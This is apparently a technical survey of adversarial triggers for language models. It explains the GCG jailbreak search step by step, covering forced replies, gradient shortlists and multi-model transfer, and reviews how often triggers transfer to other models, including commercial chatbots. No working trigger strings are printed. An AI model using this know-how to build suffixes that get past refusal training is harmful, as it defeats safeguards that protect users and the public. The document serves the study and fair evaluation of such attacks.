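# Transfer of adversarial trigger text between language models, and how to compare attack methods fairly

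## What adversarial triggers are and how they are found

An adversarial trigger is a short string, found by automated search, that changes a language model's behaviour when someone adds it to a prompt. Some triggers make a model give a wrong answer, such as classifying a favourable film review as unfavourable. Others make a chat model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Most triggers read as gibberish made of word fragments and punctuation. In work on chat models, the trigger usually comes after the user's request, so many papers call it an adversarial suffix.

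Language models read text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A trigger is a sequence of tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible triggers of 20 tokens. A search can try only a tiny fraction of them, and the methods differ mainly in how they choose which ones to try.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, defined adversarial triggers as token sequences that push a model towards one chosen prediction when attached to any input from a dataset. They attacked text classifiers, question-answering systems and the text generator GPT-2, and found that some triggers also worked on models that had not been used to find them. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied the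 idea to chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Most current trigger attacks derive from their algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents wrote new attack algorithms, counts more than 30 methods derived from GCG.

### Universality, transfer and access

The source model is the model used in the search to optimise a trigger. The target model is the model the trigger is then tested on. A trigger transfers when it succeeds on a target model that was not used in the search.

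Universality is separate from transfer. A universal trigger works across many prompts on the same model. A trigger that works on 90 of 100 prompts on its source model, but on no other model, is universal and does not transfer. A trigger made for a single prompt transfers without being universal if it also works for that prompt on a second model. The literature uses these terms loosely. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) denies that triggers are universal in the sense of working reliably across models, but it also finds that many triggers carry over to new prompts on the model that produced them. It is safer to use "universal" for success across prompts and "transfer" for success across models.

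Transfer matters because some attackers cannot see inside the model they want to attack. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send it queries and read the results. Gray-box attacks lie between the two. Papers on triggers use "white-box" more loosely, for any attack with access to the model's weights, because the weights are enough to compute gradients, which give the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the input changes. Under NIST's definitions, an attacker who has an open model's weights but not its training data would be gray-box.

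GCG needs gradients, so nobody outside the company that runs a closed model can use it on that model directly. An attacker can instead rely on transfer, running the search on an open model, whose weights are free to download, and pasting the resulting trigger into the closed one. The search then uses no target calls (responses generated by the target model), and each trial of the finished trigger uses one. Wallace and colleagues also warned that whoever finds a universal trigger can give it to people without the skill or hardware to run a search.

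How much we can infer about closed models from a weakness in an open one therefore depends on how well triggers transfer. Zou and colleagues reported substantial success on several commercial chatbots in 2023. More recent results are weaker. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), triggers optimised on a small open Qwen model partly transferred to other Qwen models but succeeded in under 2% of tests on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

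Percentages like these are attack success rates (ASR), the share of test prompts on which a judge counts the attack as a success. The judge may be a fixed rule, a classifier, another language model or a person. For triggers that cause wrong answers, the rule can be very simple. In their question-answering tests, Wallace and colleagues counted a success only when the model gave exactly the answer they had chosen in advance. Judging a reply to a harmful request takes more interpretation.

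ASR alone can overstate a trigger's effect, because some models comply with some harmful requests even without a trigger. Meade and colleagues tested several chat models without triggers on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues had published alongside GCG. Koala-7B, a model trained to imitate the answers of larger chatbots, gave harmful responses to 32% of the instructions, and Llama2-7B-Chat to none. If a trigger reached an ASR of 40% on both, it would have added 8 percentage points on Koala-7B and 40 on Llama2-7B-Chat. Meade and colleagues report this difference, ASR with the trigger minus ASR without it, as ΔASR throughout. They set negative values to zero, so a trigger that makes a model refuse more often looks the same in their results as one that does nothing.

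### The loss that the search lowers

A search over triggers needs a number to push down, and "did the model comply?" is a poor one. The answer is no for nearly every trigger, and a no gives no hint about which change would help. GCG works instead with a forced reply, a fixed set of opening words that the search tries to make the model produce. For a harmful request the forced reply is typically a short phrase that agrees to help and restates what the user wanted. The quantity to minimise is the token-forcing loss:

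L(x) = −log p(forced reply | prompt with trigger x)

Language models produce one token at a time, so the probability of the whole reply is a product of one probability per token, and the loss is a sum. If the forced reply consists of the tokens r₁, r₂, …, r_T, then

L(x) = −[log p(r₁ | prompt with x) + log p(r₂ | prompt with x, r₁) + … + log p(r_T | prompt with x, r₁ … r_{T−1})]

"Prompt with x" means everything the model receives before it answers. In a chat model, that includes the system prompt and the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. These markers differ between models, so the source and target models receive slightly different inputs even when the request and the trigger are identical.

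For example, if a model gives the three tokens of a forced reply probabilities of 0.01, 0.8 and 0.9, their product is 0.0072 and the loss, the negative natural logarithm of that product, is 4.9. Nearly all of the loss comes from the first token. The model is about to refuse, but if its reply did begin with that token, it would probably continue with the other two. A trigger that raises the first probability to 0.5 reduces the loss to 1.0.

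Zou and colleagues chose to force only the opening of the reply because they saw two drawbacks in forcing a complete harmful answer. It would prescribe one exact text where many would do, and it would tie the trigger to a single request. They also considered forcing only the first token, which had worked in earlier attacks on models that take images as well as text. In a text-only setting, however, a trigger can make an agreeable first word more likely by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke. Forcing an opening that restates the request prevents this.

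The search assumes that a model that has begun to comply will continue. The loss depends only on the wording of the opening, so it does not count compliance in different words or measure what follows. The search therefore optimises only a proxy for success.

### One step of GCG

Ideally, an attack would try every possible one-token swap and keep the best. With a 20-token trigger and a 32,000-token vocabulary, that would take 640,000 trials for each change, which is too many, so GCG uses gradients to narrow the list.

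Tokens are discrete, but gradients are defined only for continuous inputs, so we write each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary item that has a 1 for that token and 0 for every other. The model's first operation multiplies this vector by a matrix to get the token's embedding, the list of numbers that the rest of the network works on. Multiplication is differentiable, so we can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector, which has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The more negative a token's entry, the more the loss should fall if that token replaced the current one. *HotFlip* (2017) introduced this way of choosing swaps, in attacks on a classifier that read text character by character.

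With the settings that Zou and colleagues used in 2023, one GCG step on a 20-token trigger goes as follows.

1. Run the model forwards and backwards once on the current trigger to get the gradient at all 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative entries. This gives 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlist. Each one changes a single token of the current trigger.
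4. Run the model forwards on each of the 512 new triggers and compute its exact loss.
5. Keep the one with the lowest loss and start again from there.

Chance plays a large part in GCG's search. Each step scores a batch of 512 random draws from a shortlist of 5,120 swaps, so it has only about a 10% chance of scoring the best swap on the shortlist. The published algorithm also keeps the best candidate in the batch even when every candidate is worse than the current trigger, so the loss can go up from one step to the next.

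Step 4 is there because the gradient is a rough guide. As an invented example, suppose the current trigger has a loss of 4.0 and three tokens could replace the one at a given position.

| Candidate | Change that the gradient predicts | Loss that this implies | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| B | −0.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| C | −0.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

A search that used only the gradient would choose A and make the trigger worse. GCG scores all three and chooses C, which ranked last by gradient.

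The gradient correctly gives the slope of the loss at the current token, but swapping in A is too large a change for that slope to predict the new loss reliably. Suppose the loss is 4 − 1.5t + 1.8t² as t goes from 0 at the current token to 1 at A. The loss falls steeply at first, reaches a minimum of about 3.7 at t = 0.42, and rises to 4.3 at A. A blend of the two tokens would have lowered the loss, but the vocabulary contains no blends. The example also shows that a short shortlist can miss a better token. If the search had kept only the two highest-ranked tokens, it would have chosen B without ever scoring C.

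*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) gives the same reason for scoring candidates exactly. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how noisy the gradient's ranking is. They used GCG to find text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Starting from saved states of earlier searches, they drew new swaps from the 1,024 highest-ranked tokens and recorded which ones helped. The helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the ranks, so a token near the top was not much more likely to help than one several hundred places down, although the largest gains clustered near the top. When they drew candidates from the model's own next-token predictions instead, many of the helpful ones had poor gradient ranks; the worst-ranked were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. The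 proportions may well differ in attacks, which try to force a reply rather than activate a feature, but attacks use the same gradient estimate, and it has the same weakness there.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the true gradient in GCG with a prediction that takes less compute, and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. This can work because GCG uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to test, then selects among them by their exact loss.

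### How GCG differs from AutoPrompt

GCG is a small modification of AutoPrompt, a method that Shin, Razeghi and colleagues introduced in *AutoPrompt* (2020) to find out what a language model had learned in training. It searches for trigger tokens that help the model fill in a blank correctly. Like GCG, AutoPrompt uses the gradient to shortlist tokens and then scores the shortlisted tokens exactly. Unlike GCG, it chooses one position before it considers any candidates, and tries every swap in that step at that position. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), which reused the method, specifies that the position is random. That version also discards any swap that fails to lower the loss, which GCG's published algorithm does not do.

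GCG spreads its batch over the whole trigger. With 512 candidates and 20 positions, each position gets about 26 on average. AutoPrompt would use all 512 on one position, and if no swap there helps much, the step is wasted. Zou and colleagues gave both methods a batch of 512 and a shortlist of 256 tokens per position. Taken at face value, these settings also handicap AutoPrompt, because its batch can contain at most 256 different swaps, while a GCG batch can contain 512. Zou and colleagues found GCG clearly better at equal batch size and attributed this to the change in how it treats positions.

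### Many prompts and several source models

So far the search has had one prompt and one model. To find a universal trigger, GCG optimises a single trigger against a set of training prompts, each with its own forced reply. To encourage transfer, it uses several source models as well. In both cases the method is addition:

L_total(x) = sum of L(x) over all training prompts and all source models

At each step, GCG adds up the gradients from every prompt and model to make the shortlist, then adds up the exact losses to choose a swap from it. Wallace and colleagues similarly averaged the gradients of two classifiers in 2019. Zou and colleagues limit the length of each gradient vector before adding it, so that one prompt or model with very steep gradients doesn't determine the shortlist. They don't limit the losses in this way. GCG will therefore choose a swap that lowers the loss by 1.5 on one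 source model and raises it by 0.5 on another over a swap that lowers both by 0.4, because the total falls by 1.0 rather than 0.8.

They also found that adding the training prompts gradually worked better. The search begins with one prompt and adds the next only when the current trigger succeeds on all the prompts so far.

Adding gradients from several models is simple only when the models share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens and numbers them. The gradient is a list with one entry per vocabulary item. If two models use the same tokenizer, entry 5,000 refers to the same piece of text in both, so their gradients can be added entry by entry. With different tokenizers, the lists may have different lengths, and entry 5,000 may be a comma in one and half a word in the other. The trigger may also be 20 tokens long for one model and 27 for the other. A search could still convert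 each candidate to text and score it on both models, but it would have no common gradient for choosing the shortlist.

The need for matching tokenizers restricts which source models researchers can combine. Zou and colleagues used variants of Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models built on the same base. Meade and colleagues wanted to combine models trained on human or AI preferences to refuse harmful requests, but could not pair the Llama 2 models with Gemma or Starling because the tokenizers did not match. The restriction applies only to the search, since anyone can paste a finished trigger into any model.

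### The choices in a trigger search

Running GCG requires choosing several settings, and the ones from 2023 are still common. For example, *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on defending against transfer, uses 500 steps, 512 candidates per step, a shortlist of 256 and triggers of 20 tokens. *Talking Nonsense* (2024), a study of how language models handle gibberish prompts, instead uses half as many candidates per step and twice as many steps.

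| Choice | What it controls | Examples from published work |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger length | How many tokens the search can change | 20 (Zou and colleagues); 3 to 6 for sentiment analysis (Shin and colleagues) |
| Candidates per position | How far down the gradient's ranking the shortlist goes | 256 (Zou and colleagues); 10 or 100 for sentiment analysis (Shin and colleagues) |
| Batch size | How many swaps get an exact score at each step | 512 (Zou and colleagues); 256 (*Talking Nonsense*) |
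| Steps | How many times the trigger can change | 500 (Zou and colleagues); 1,000 (*Talking Nonsense*) |
| Seeds | How many independent runs there are | 3 for each set of source models (Meade and colleagues) |
| Training prompts | Which requests the trigger has to work on during the search | 25 (Zou and colleagues; Meade and colleagues) |
| Source models | Which models supply the gradients and losses | 1, 2 or 4 (Zou and colleagues) |
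| Stopping rule | When the search ends and which trigger it returns | Lowest loss after 500 steps (Zou and colleagues); 24 hours at most, or sooner at a loss threshold (Meade and colleagues) |

Longer triggers are more effective, but they are also easier to spot. Wallace and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier that classified 86% of favourable reviews correctly. A one-word trigger cut that accuracy to 46%, a three-word trigger to 29% and a ten-word trigger to 13%. If one attack method uses 20 tokens and another uses 40, the difference in their results will partly reflect trigger length.

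The random seed matters because different random draws lead the search down different paths. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from identical starting text, and the final results typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation that ordinary text had produced. In attacks, the seed can determine whether a run succeeds at all. Meade and colleagues optimised three triggers on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat together, and two of the three drew no harmful response from either model on AdvBench, so a researcher who did only one run could have honestly reported either success or failure.

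The choice of training prompts affects how well a search can test whether a trigger is universal. AdvBench contains many near-duplicates (25 of its instructions share one keyword), and success on 25 versions of much the same request is little evidence of universality. Meade and colleagues switched to a more varied subset of 50, using half for the search and holding back the rest.

A stopping rule combines two decisions, when to end the search and which of the triggers found along the way to keep. In 24 hours, a search on a large model gets through fewer steps than one on a small model, and Meade and colleagues say that some of their runs had not converged when time ran out. Running more steps can also reduce transfer. In one of Zou and colleagues' runs with four source models, success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, while the loss on the source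 models levelled off at a low value. They interpret this as a sign of overfitting, in which the trigger fits its source models more closely and becomes less effective on other models. In such a run, a rule that keeps the trigger with the lowest source loss would pick one from late in the search, after transfer had begun to decline.

In 2020, Shin and colleagues separated their data more carefully than GCG does. They shortlisted tokens on one batch of data, scored them on a second, chose the final trigger on separate development data, and reported results on a held-out test set. GCG as published shortlists, scores and selects on the same training prompts.

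The table could also include other choices, such as the starting text and the wording of the forced reply. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) tests triggers placed before the request as well as after it, both on the source model and across models.

### What a search costs

The exact scoring in step 4 accounts for nearly all of the expense. One evaluation is one forward pass that gives the loss of one candidate trigger on one prompt and one model. At the 2023 settings, a search with a single prompt and a single source model needs

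512 candidates × 500 steps = 256,000 evaluations.

*Talking Nonsense* tests 256 candidates at each of 1,000 steps, which also comes to 256,000 candidates in total. The two searches therefore need the same amount of computation, but *Talking Nonsense* takes more steps and chooses from fewer candidates at each one.

Computing the gradients adds very little computation. *Claudini* uses the usual approximation that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. The forward and backward passes for the gradient therefore take as much computation as three evaluations, or about 0.6% of the step, while the scoring takes 512 evaluations. A 7-billion-parameter model with 100 tokens of prompt, trigger and forced reply needs around 1.4 × 10^12 operations per evaluation, and the whole search takes about 3.6 × 10^17.

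With more prompts and models the bill grows in proportion. For 25 training prompts and two source models, the maximum is

256,000 × 25 × 2 = 12.8 million evaluations.

The actual total is lower when the search adds prompts gradually. If it added a new prompt every 20 steps, the average number in use would be 13 and the total would be about 6.7 million. If the trigger never got past the first prompt, the total for the two models would be only 512,000. Two runs with identical settings can therefore differ 25-fold in computation, depending on how quickly the trigger succeeds on the early prompts.

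## Transfer of triggers that cause wrong answers

Transfer is easier to measure for triggers that cause wrong answers than for triggers that overcome refusals, because the judge can compare each answer with a known one, such as the label on a film review or the solution to a mathematics problem. This check takes almost no effort and works the same way for every target model.

The trigger may change what the correct answer is, so that the model's new answer is not an error. It may also have no more effect than any other added text. Several well-known results have one of these problems.

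### The four tasks of 2019

Wallace and colleagues state that their triggers transferred on every task, but the evidence varies a lot between tasks. For sentiment analysis, they attacked each classifier directly, so the results are for source models. Three added words cut one classifier's accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%, and a four-character string cut another's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

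The strongest transfer came in natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence implies a second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The trigger was a single word placed before the second sentence. The attack used gradients from two source models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, and targeted a version of Decomposable Attention with ELMo embeddings, which depend on a word's context. The table gives accuracy without a trigger and average accuracy with the five best trigger words for each label.

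| Correct label | ESIM (source) | Decomposable Attention (source) | Decomposable Attention with ELMo (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% → 0.8% | 89.5% → 0.5% | 90.9% → 0.6% |
| Neutral | 84.6% → 3.8% | 79.7% → 16.1% | 83.0% → 19.0% |
| Contradiction | 86.3% → 78.3% | 84.8% → 66.6% | 85.2% → 65.8% |

The target model did about as badly as the Decomposable Attention source model throughout, but it had the same architecture as that source and was trained on the same data as both source models.

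In reading comprehension, the model answers a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer for each type of question, surrounded it with optimised words and put the result at the start of the paragraph. The source model was BiDAF. The targets were QANet, which has a different architecture, and two BiDAF variants that represent words differently. As a control, they also inserted the false answer by itself. Each cell below gives the ASR with the full trigger, then with the false answer alone.

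| Question | BiDAF (source) | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% / 0.6% | 14.2% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 12.9% | 20.6% / 0.0% |
| Who | 48.3% / 13.8% | 21.9% / 14.5% | 4.2% / 1.0% | 15.4% / 10.4% |
| When | 44.0% / 28.6% | 20.8% / 19.2% | 31.4% / 26.5% | 18.0% / 7.7% |
| Where | 46.7% / 16.9% | 9.4% / 5.4% | 5.9% / 0.6% | 9.4% / 0.2% |

On "when" questions, QANet gave the false date 20.8% of the time with the full trigger and 19.2% of the time in the control, which used the date alone, so the optimised words contributed little to the apparent transfer. Averaged over the four question types, those words added 28 percentage points to the success rate on the source model, 11 to 13 on the BiDAF variants, and only 6 on QANet.

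Adding a second source model improved transfer in seven of nine comparisons on "who", "when" and "where" questions, even though it was only another BiDAF trained from a different random seed. Success on the original source model fell. Deleting some of the trigger's tokens also raised success on "why" questions against the ELMo variant from 49.7% to 72.9%, which is evidently the 72% in the paper's abstract. But Wallace and colleagues chose which tokens to delete by querying the ELMo variant, so this figure does not measure transfer.

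Text generation has no correct answer to check against. Wallace and colleagues optimised a trigger to make the smallest GPT-2 model produce racist text, then labelled samples by hand. They found explicit racism in 63 of 100 samples from that model and 58 of 100 from a GPT-2 model three times the size. A control prompt containing only the trigger's one meaningful word produced it in 2 of 100 samples from the smaller model, and they report no control result for the larger one. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) found in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* that the same trigger also worked on OPT-350M, a model from a different developer, but they give no rate.

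### What shared training data contributes

Wallace and colleagues point out that the models they attacked had learned from the same dataset. In the inference task, this may explain most of the transfer. The dataset, SNLI, contains accidental associations between labels and individual words in the second sentence. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures their strength:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

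Suppose a third of all sentence pairs are contradictions, but 90% of the pairs containing a certain word are. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.333 = 2.7, and its natural logarithm, 1.0, is the word's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the "contradiction" label. A word with no association with the label would score 0. Wallace and colleagues list ten trigger words that push models towards "contradiction", and all ten rank in the top 3% of the dataset's vocabulary by PMI with that label.

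They then skipped the search and prepended words with very high PMI. Three such words cut the Decomposable Attention model's accuracy on entailment pairs to between 1.5% and 3.8%. This attack requires only the dataset, not access to a model. The triggers could transfer between models that differ internally because each model had learned the same bias from the same examples.

Fact-checking models have a similar weakness. In *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021), 8 of the 18 best triggers were negation words. Putting a negation word in front of a claim can reverse its meaning, so a model that then changes its verdict may be right. Effective triggers were harder to find when the search also had to preserve the claim's meaning.

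Word associations explain much less in reading comprehension. Wallace and colleagues built 20 triggers per question type from high-PMI words, and even the best did only slightly better than the false answer alone. Instead, the models all seem to match answers to question types. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, BiDAF gave the planted answer to every "who", "when" and "where" question. A model that answers "when" questions with any date will often pick a planted one, which would also explain why the date alone did so well on QANet.

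In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of architecture on transfer from the effect of data. They wanted triggers that read like English, so they searched over the inputs to a text generator instead of over tokens. Human raters judged 44% of the resulting triggers natural, compared with 23% for the 2019 method and 83% for real text. The table shows how many percentage points the target's accuracy fell when a trigger was added. SST and IMDB are collections of film reviews.

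| Source → target | What changed | Favourable reviews | Unfavourable reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM → BERT | Architecture | 14 | 51 |
| BERT → LSTM | Architecture | 41 | 25 |
| SST → IMDB | Training data | 29 | 18 |
| IMDB → SST | Training data | 34 | 30 |

The first two rows show transfer between an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, and BERT, a transformer. These designs are quite different, but both classifiers were trained on SST. The last two rows compare LSTMs trained on different reviews, but English film reviews from different sources probably share many word associations. Song and colleagues never changed the architecture and the training data together, which would have been the harder test.

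Fluent triggers also carry meaning. Song and colleagues kept words on a sentiment list out of their triggers, but one trigger against favourable reviews still describes an accident. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the gloomy content. Ordinary sentences of similar length and tone would control for this better than random gibberish.

### Reasoning models, graders and small language models

More recent work mostly targets general-purpose language models. These models were not all trained on the same small labelled dataset, although the source and target models are often still related.

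Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for irrelevant sentences that make reasoning models fail at mathematics. These models write long chains of working before they answer, which makes searching on them slow, so the source model was DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model from the same family as the main target, DeepSeek R1. Another language model rewrote 1,618 problems that V3 could solve, up to 20 times each, and V3 got 574 of the problems wrong. R1 failed on 114 of those, a transfer rate of about 20%.

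A manual check found that only 60% of the rewritten problems still meant the same as the originals, and that R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 real failures, so the transfer rate is closer to 10%.

Rajeev and colleagues took three all-purpose sentences from the successes: some financial advice, a fact about cats and a question suggesting a number. They added them to 225 new problems. The headline result is that errors roughly tripled, from 1.5% to 4.5% on R1 and from 2.8% to 8.0% on a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. But the higher figures count a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to an error, while the lower ones are error rates for single runs of the original problem. Three attempts give more chances to fail than one, even if the sentences do nothing. With independent errors at 1.5% per attempt, the chance of at least one in three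 attempts is

1 − 0.985³ = 4.4%.

The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%. Real errors cluster on hard problems, so three reruns without the trigger sentences would probably produce a lower rate. Still, three independent attempts would roughly triple the error rate even without the triggers, so the reported tripling is weak evidence that they work.

The results for single sentences avoid this problem. The advice multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7 and the suggested number multiplied it by 2.0, while the sentence about cats apparently had no effect (a factor of 1.0). Doubling a 1.5% error rate on 225 problems means about seven errors instead of three or four.

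Language models also work as graders of other texts. A meaningless phrase should not raise a text's score, so any consistent increase is an error. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, built phrases on FlanT5-xl, a model with 3 billion parameters, by repeatedly adding the English word that most raised its scores. They then attached the phrases to new summaries and dialogue replies, which the models graded from 1 to 5 for overall quality. The control was the same text without the phrase. These are the average scores without and with a four-word phrase:

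| Grader | Summaries | Dialogue replies |
|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl (source) | 3.73 → 4.74 | 2.93 → 4.63 |
| Llama-2 7B | 3.74 → 4.44 | 2.32 → 3.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.92 → 1.83 | 1.57 → 1.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 → 3.52 | 2.57 → 2.36 |

Only Llama-2 gave clearly higher scores on both tasks. Transfer also depended on the length of the phrase and on which quality the grader was scoring. The first three words of the dialogue phrase raised GPT-3.5's average to 3.61, but adding the fourth removed the gain. Raina and colleagues suggest that longer phrases may overfit the source model. A different phrase, optimised for how well a reply continues the conversation, raised Mistral's average on that measure from 2.01 to 3.27. They report an even larger rise for GPT-3.5, but the figures are identical to those for FlanT5-xl, so one set is presumably a copying error.

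In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) attacked small language models used as classifiers. Tokens are discrete, so gradients can't adjust them smoothly. Gumbel–softmax relaxation instead uses gradients to adjust a weighted blend of tokens at each suffix position, then keeps the token with the highest weight when the search ends. They optimized suffixes on Qwen2-1.5B, tested them on Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama-1.1B, and compared the results with accuracy without a suffix. On Phi-1.5, a four-token suffix lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in physical reasoning and by 45 points in paraphrase detection, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same.

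The 45-point loss is odd because suffixes of 4, 6 and 10 tokens all produced exactly the same drop, from 73% to about 28%. Phi-1.5's accuracy on a two-label inference task also fell by the same amount for all three suffixes, from 57% to 43%. In both tasks, the accuracies before and after add up to about 100%, as they would if Phi-1.5 had given one answer to every question and then switched to the other. If so, the suffixes did change Phi-1.5's answers, but the size of the drop mainly reflects how many test questions have each label.

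Soor and colleagues did not test random text, but they did test four-token suffixes from three older methods. These changed Phi-1.5's accuracy on paraphrases by only about 1 point each, which is reasonable evidence that not just any gibberish would cause the switch. The effect also disappeared when the prompt included four worked examples.

### The random-text control

Adding any text to a prompt makes it longer, moves the question relative to the end and gives the model something else to respond to. Subtracting the error rate without a trigger, as ΔASR does, leaves all of these effects in the result. Random text helps to separate them:

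ASR(trigger) − ASR(no added text) = [ASR(random text) − ASR(no added text)] + [ASR(trigger) − ASR(random text)]

Only the difference between the trigger and random text is evidence that the search found something.

Unoptimised text can have large effects. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten fixed responses with no content, such as a punctuation mark or a stock phrase announcing a solution, on models that grade answers to reasoning problems. Some graders accepted them as correct up to 80% of the time. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists GPT-4o and Claude 4 among the models affected. An optimised trigger with an 80% success rate on such a grader might therefore work no better than a colon.

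*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) used a much better control. It attacked Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text, on nine classification datasets. For each dataset, the researchers used ten documents to search for one suffix, then tested it on new documents that Jev classified correctly and confidently. They banned words related to the question's subject from the suffixes to keep the correct answer the same. The suffixes reversed 114 of 264 decisions (43%), while a neutral note and the search's starting text each reversed none. Zero reversals in 264 trials could still mean a true rate of about 1%, but that is far too low to explain the 43%.

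Liu and colleagues also tested each suffix on the other eight datasets, where it reversed 18% of decisions on average. One suffix reversed at least 90% of decisions on five of the eight. These tests all used the same model, so they show universality across tasks, not transfer between models.

A good control matches the trigger's length, position and general style. It should include several random strings, since any one might be unusually harmful or harmless, and it needs as many attempts per question as the trigger. It also has to be run on every target. In the 2019 reading-comprehension tests, the bare false date succeeded on 26.5% of "when" questions with one BiDAF variant and 7.7% with another, so a control run on only one variant would have given the wrong baseline for the other.

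## Transfer of triggers that overcome refusals

In 2023 Zou and colleagues reported that triggers optimised on small open models made several commercial chatbots comply with harmful requests. A year later Meade and colleagues repeated the searches, tested the triggers on 13 open models and found that they had no effect on many of them. Both sets of results hold up fairly well. Much of the disagreement comes from the teams' different choices of target models, and some of it from searches that never produced a working trigger.

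### The 2023 test

Zou and colleagues made three triggers for their transfer test. Two came from searches on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B with different random seeds. The third came from a search on those two models plus Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B. Every search used 25 harmful requests from AdvBench. The team then attached the triggers to 388 other requests and tested them on models that the searches had not used.

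The two baselines were the request alone and the request followed by a plain-English instruction to open the reply with an agreeable phrase. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and plain-English instruction | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna triggers | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
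| The Vicuna and Guanaco trigger | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |

For the trigger with four source models, ΔASR was 46 percentage points on GPT-3.5, 38 on Claude 1 and 21 on GPT-4. On Claude 2 it was 1.8 points, or seven requests out of 388. These results are for one trigger at a time, whereas the better-known figures, such as 86.6% on GPT-3.5, count a request as a success if any of several triggers works on it.

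On GPT-4, the plain-English instruction reached 13.1% without any search, and the optimised trigger scored 16 points higher. There was no random-text control. Random text seems very unlikely to raise GPT-3.5 from 1.8% to 47.4%, but a gain of a few points on GPT-4 would be less surprising.

The PaLM-2 column measures something different from the others. For GPT and Claude models the team took one response per request, with random sampling turned off. For PaLM-2 they drew eight responses and counted a success if any of them was harmful. If every request had the same chance p of success on each draw, then

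1 − (1 − p)⁸ = 0.361, which gives p = 5.4%.

The true rate per response is higher if some requests succeed nearly every time and others never do. It could be anywhere from 5.4% to 36.1%, so the table doesn't show whether PaLM-2 was more or less vulnerable than GPT-4.

The last two rows are only weak evidence that adding the Guanaco models helped on Claude 1 and hurt on GPT-4, because there was only one search with four source models, and a different seed might have reversed either result.

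On open models, the best of the three triggers succeeded close to 100% of the time on several targets but did much worse on ChatGLM-6B. The near-perfect result on Pythia-12B is uninformative because that model also complied nearly every time with the plain-English instruction. The paper's example of Claude 2 complying is also confounded, because it came after a word game that a person had set up earlier in the conversation to disguise key terms.

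### Two ways to train a model to refuse

Meade and colleagues sorted their target models by how developers had trained them to refuse. The first method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example prompts with good replies, including refusals of harmful requests, and adjust the model's weights to lower

−log p(good reply | prompt).

This is the same kind of quantity as the token-forcing loss. Training lowers it by changing the model, and a trigger search lowers it by changing the prompt.

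The second method, preference optimisation, uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a label for which one is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict these labels, then adjust the chat model by trial and error until its replies score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and lowers this loss:

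L = −log σ( β × [ log (p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − log (p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one, p is the probability under the current model, and p₀ is the probability before this stage of training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred reply becomes twice as likely, and the rejected one becomes one-tenth as likely. The bracket is then 0.7 + 2.3 = 3.0, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55, mostly because the rejected reply became less likely.

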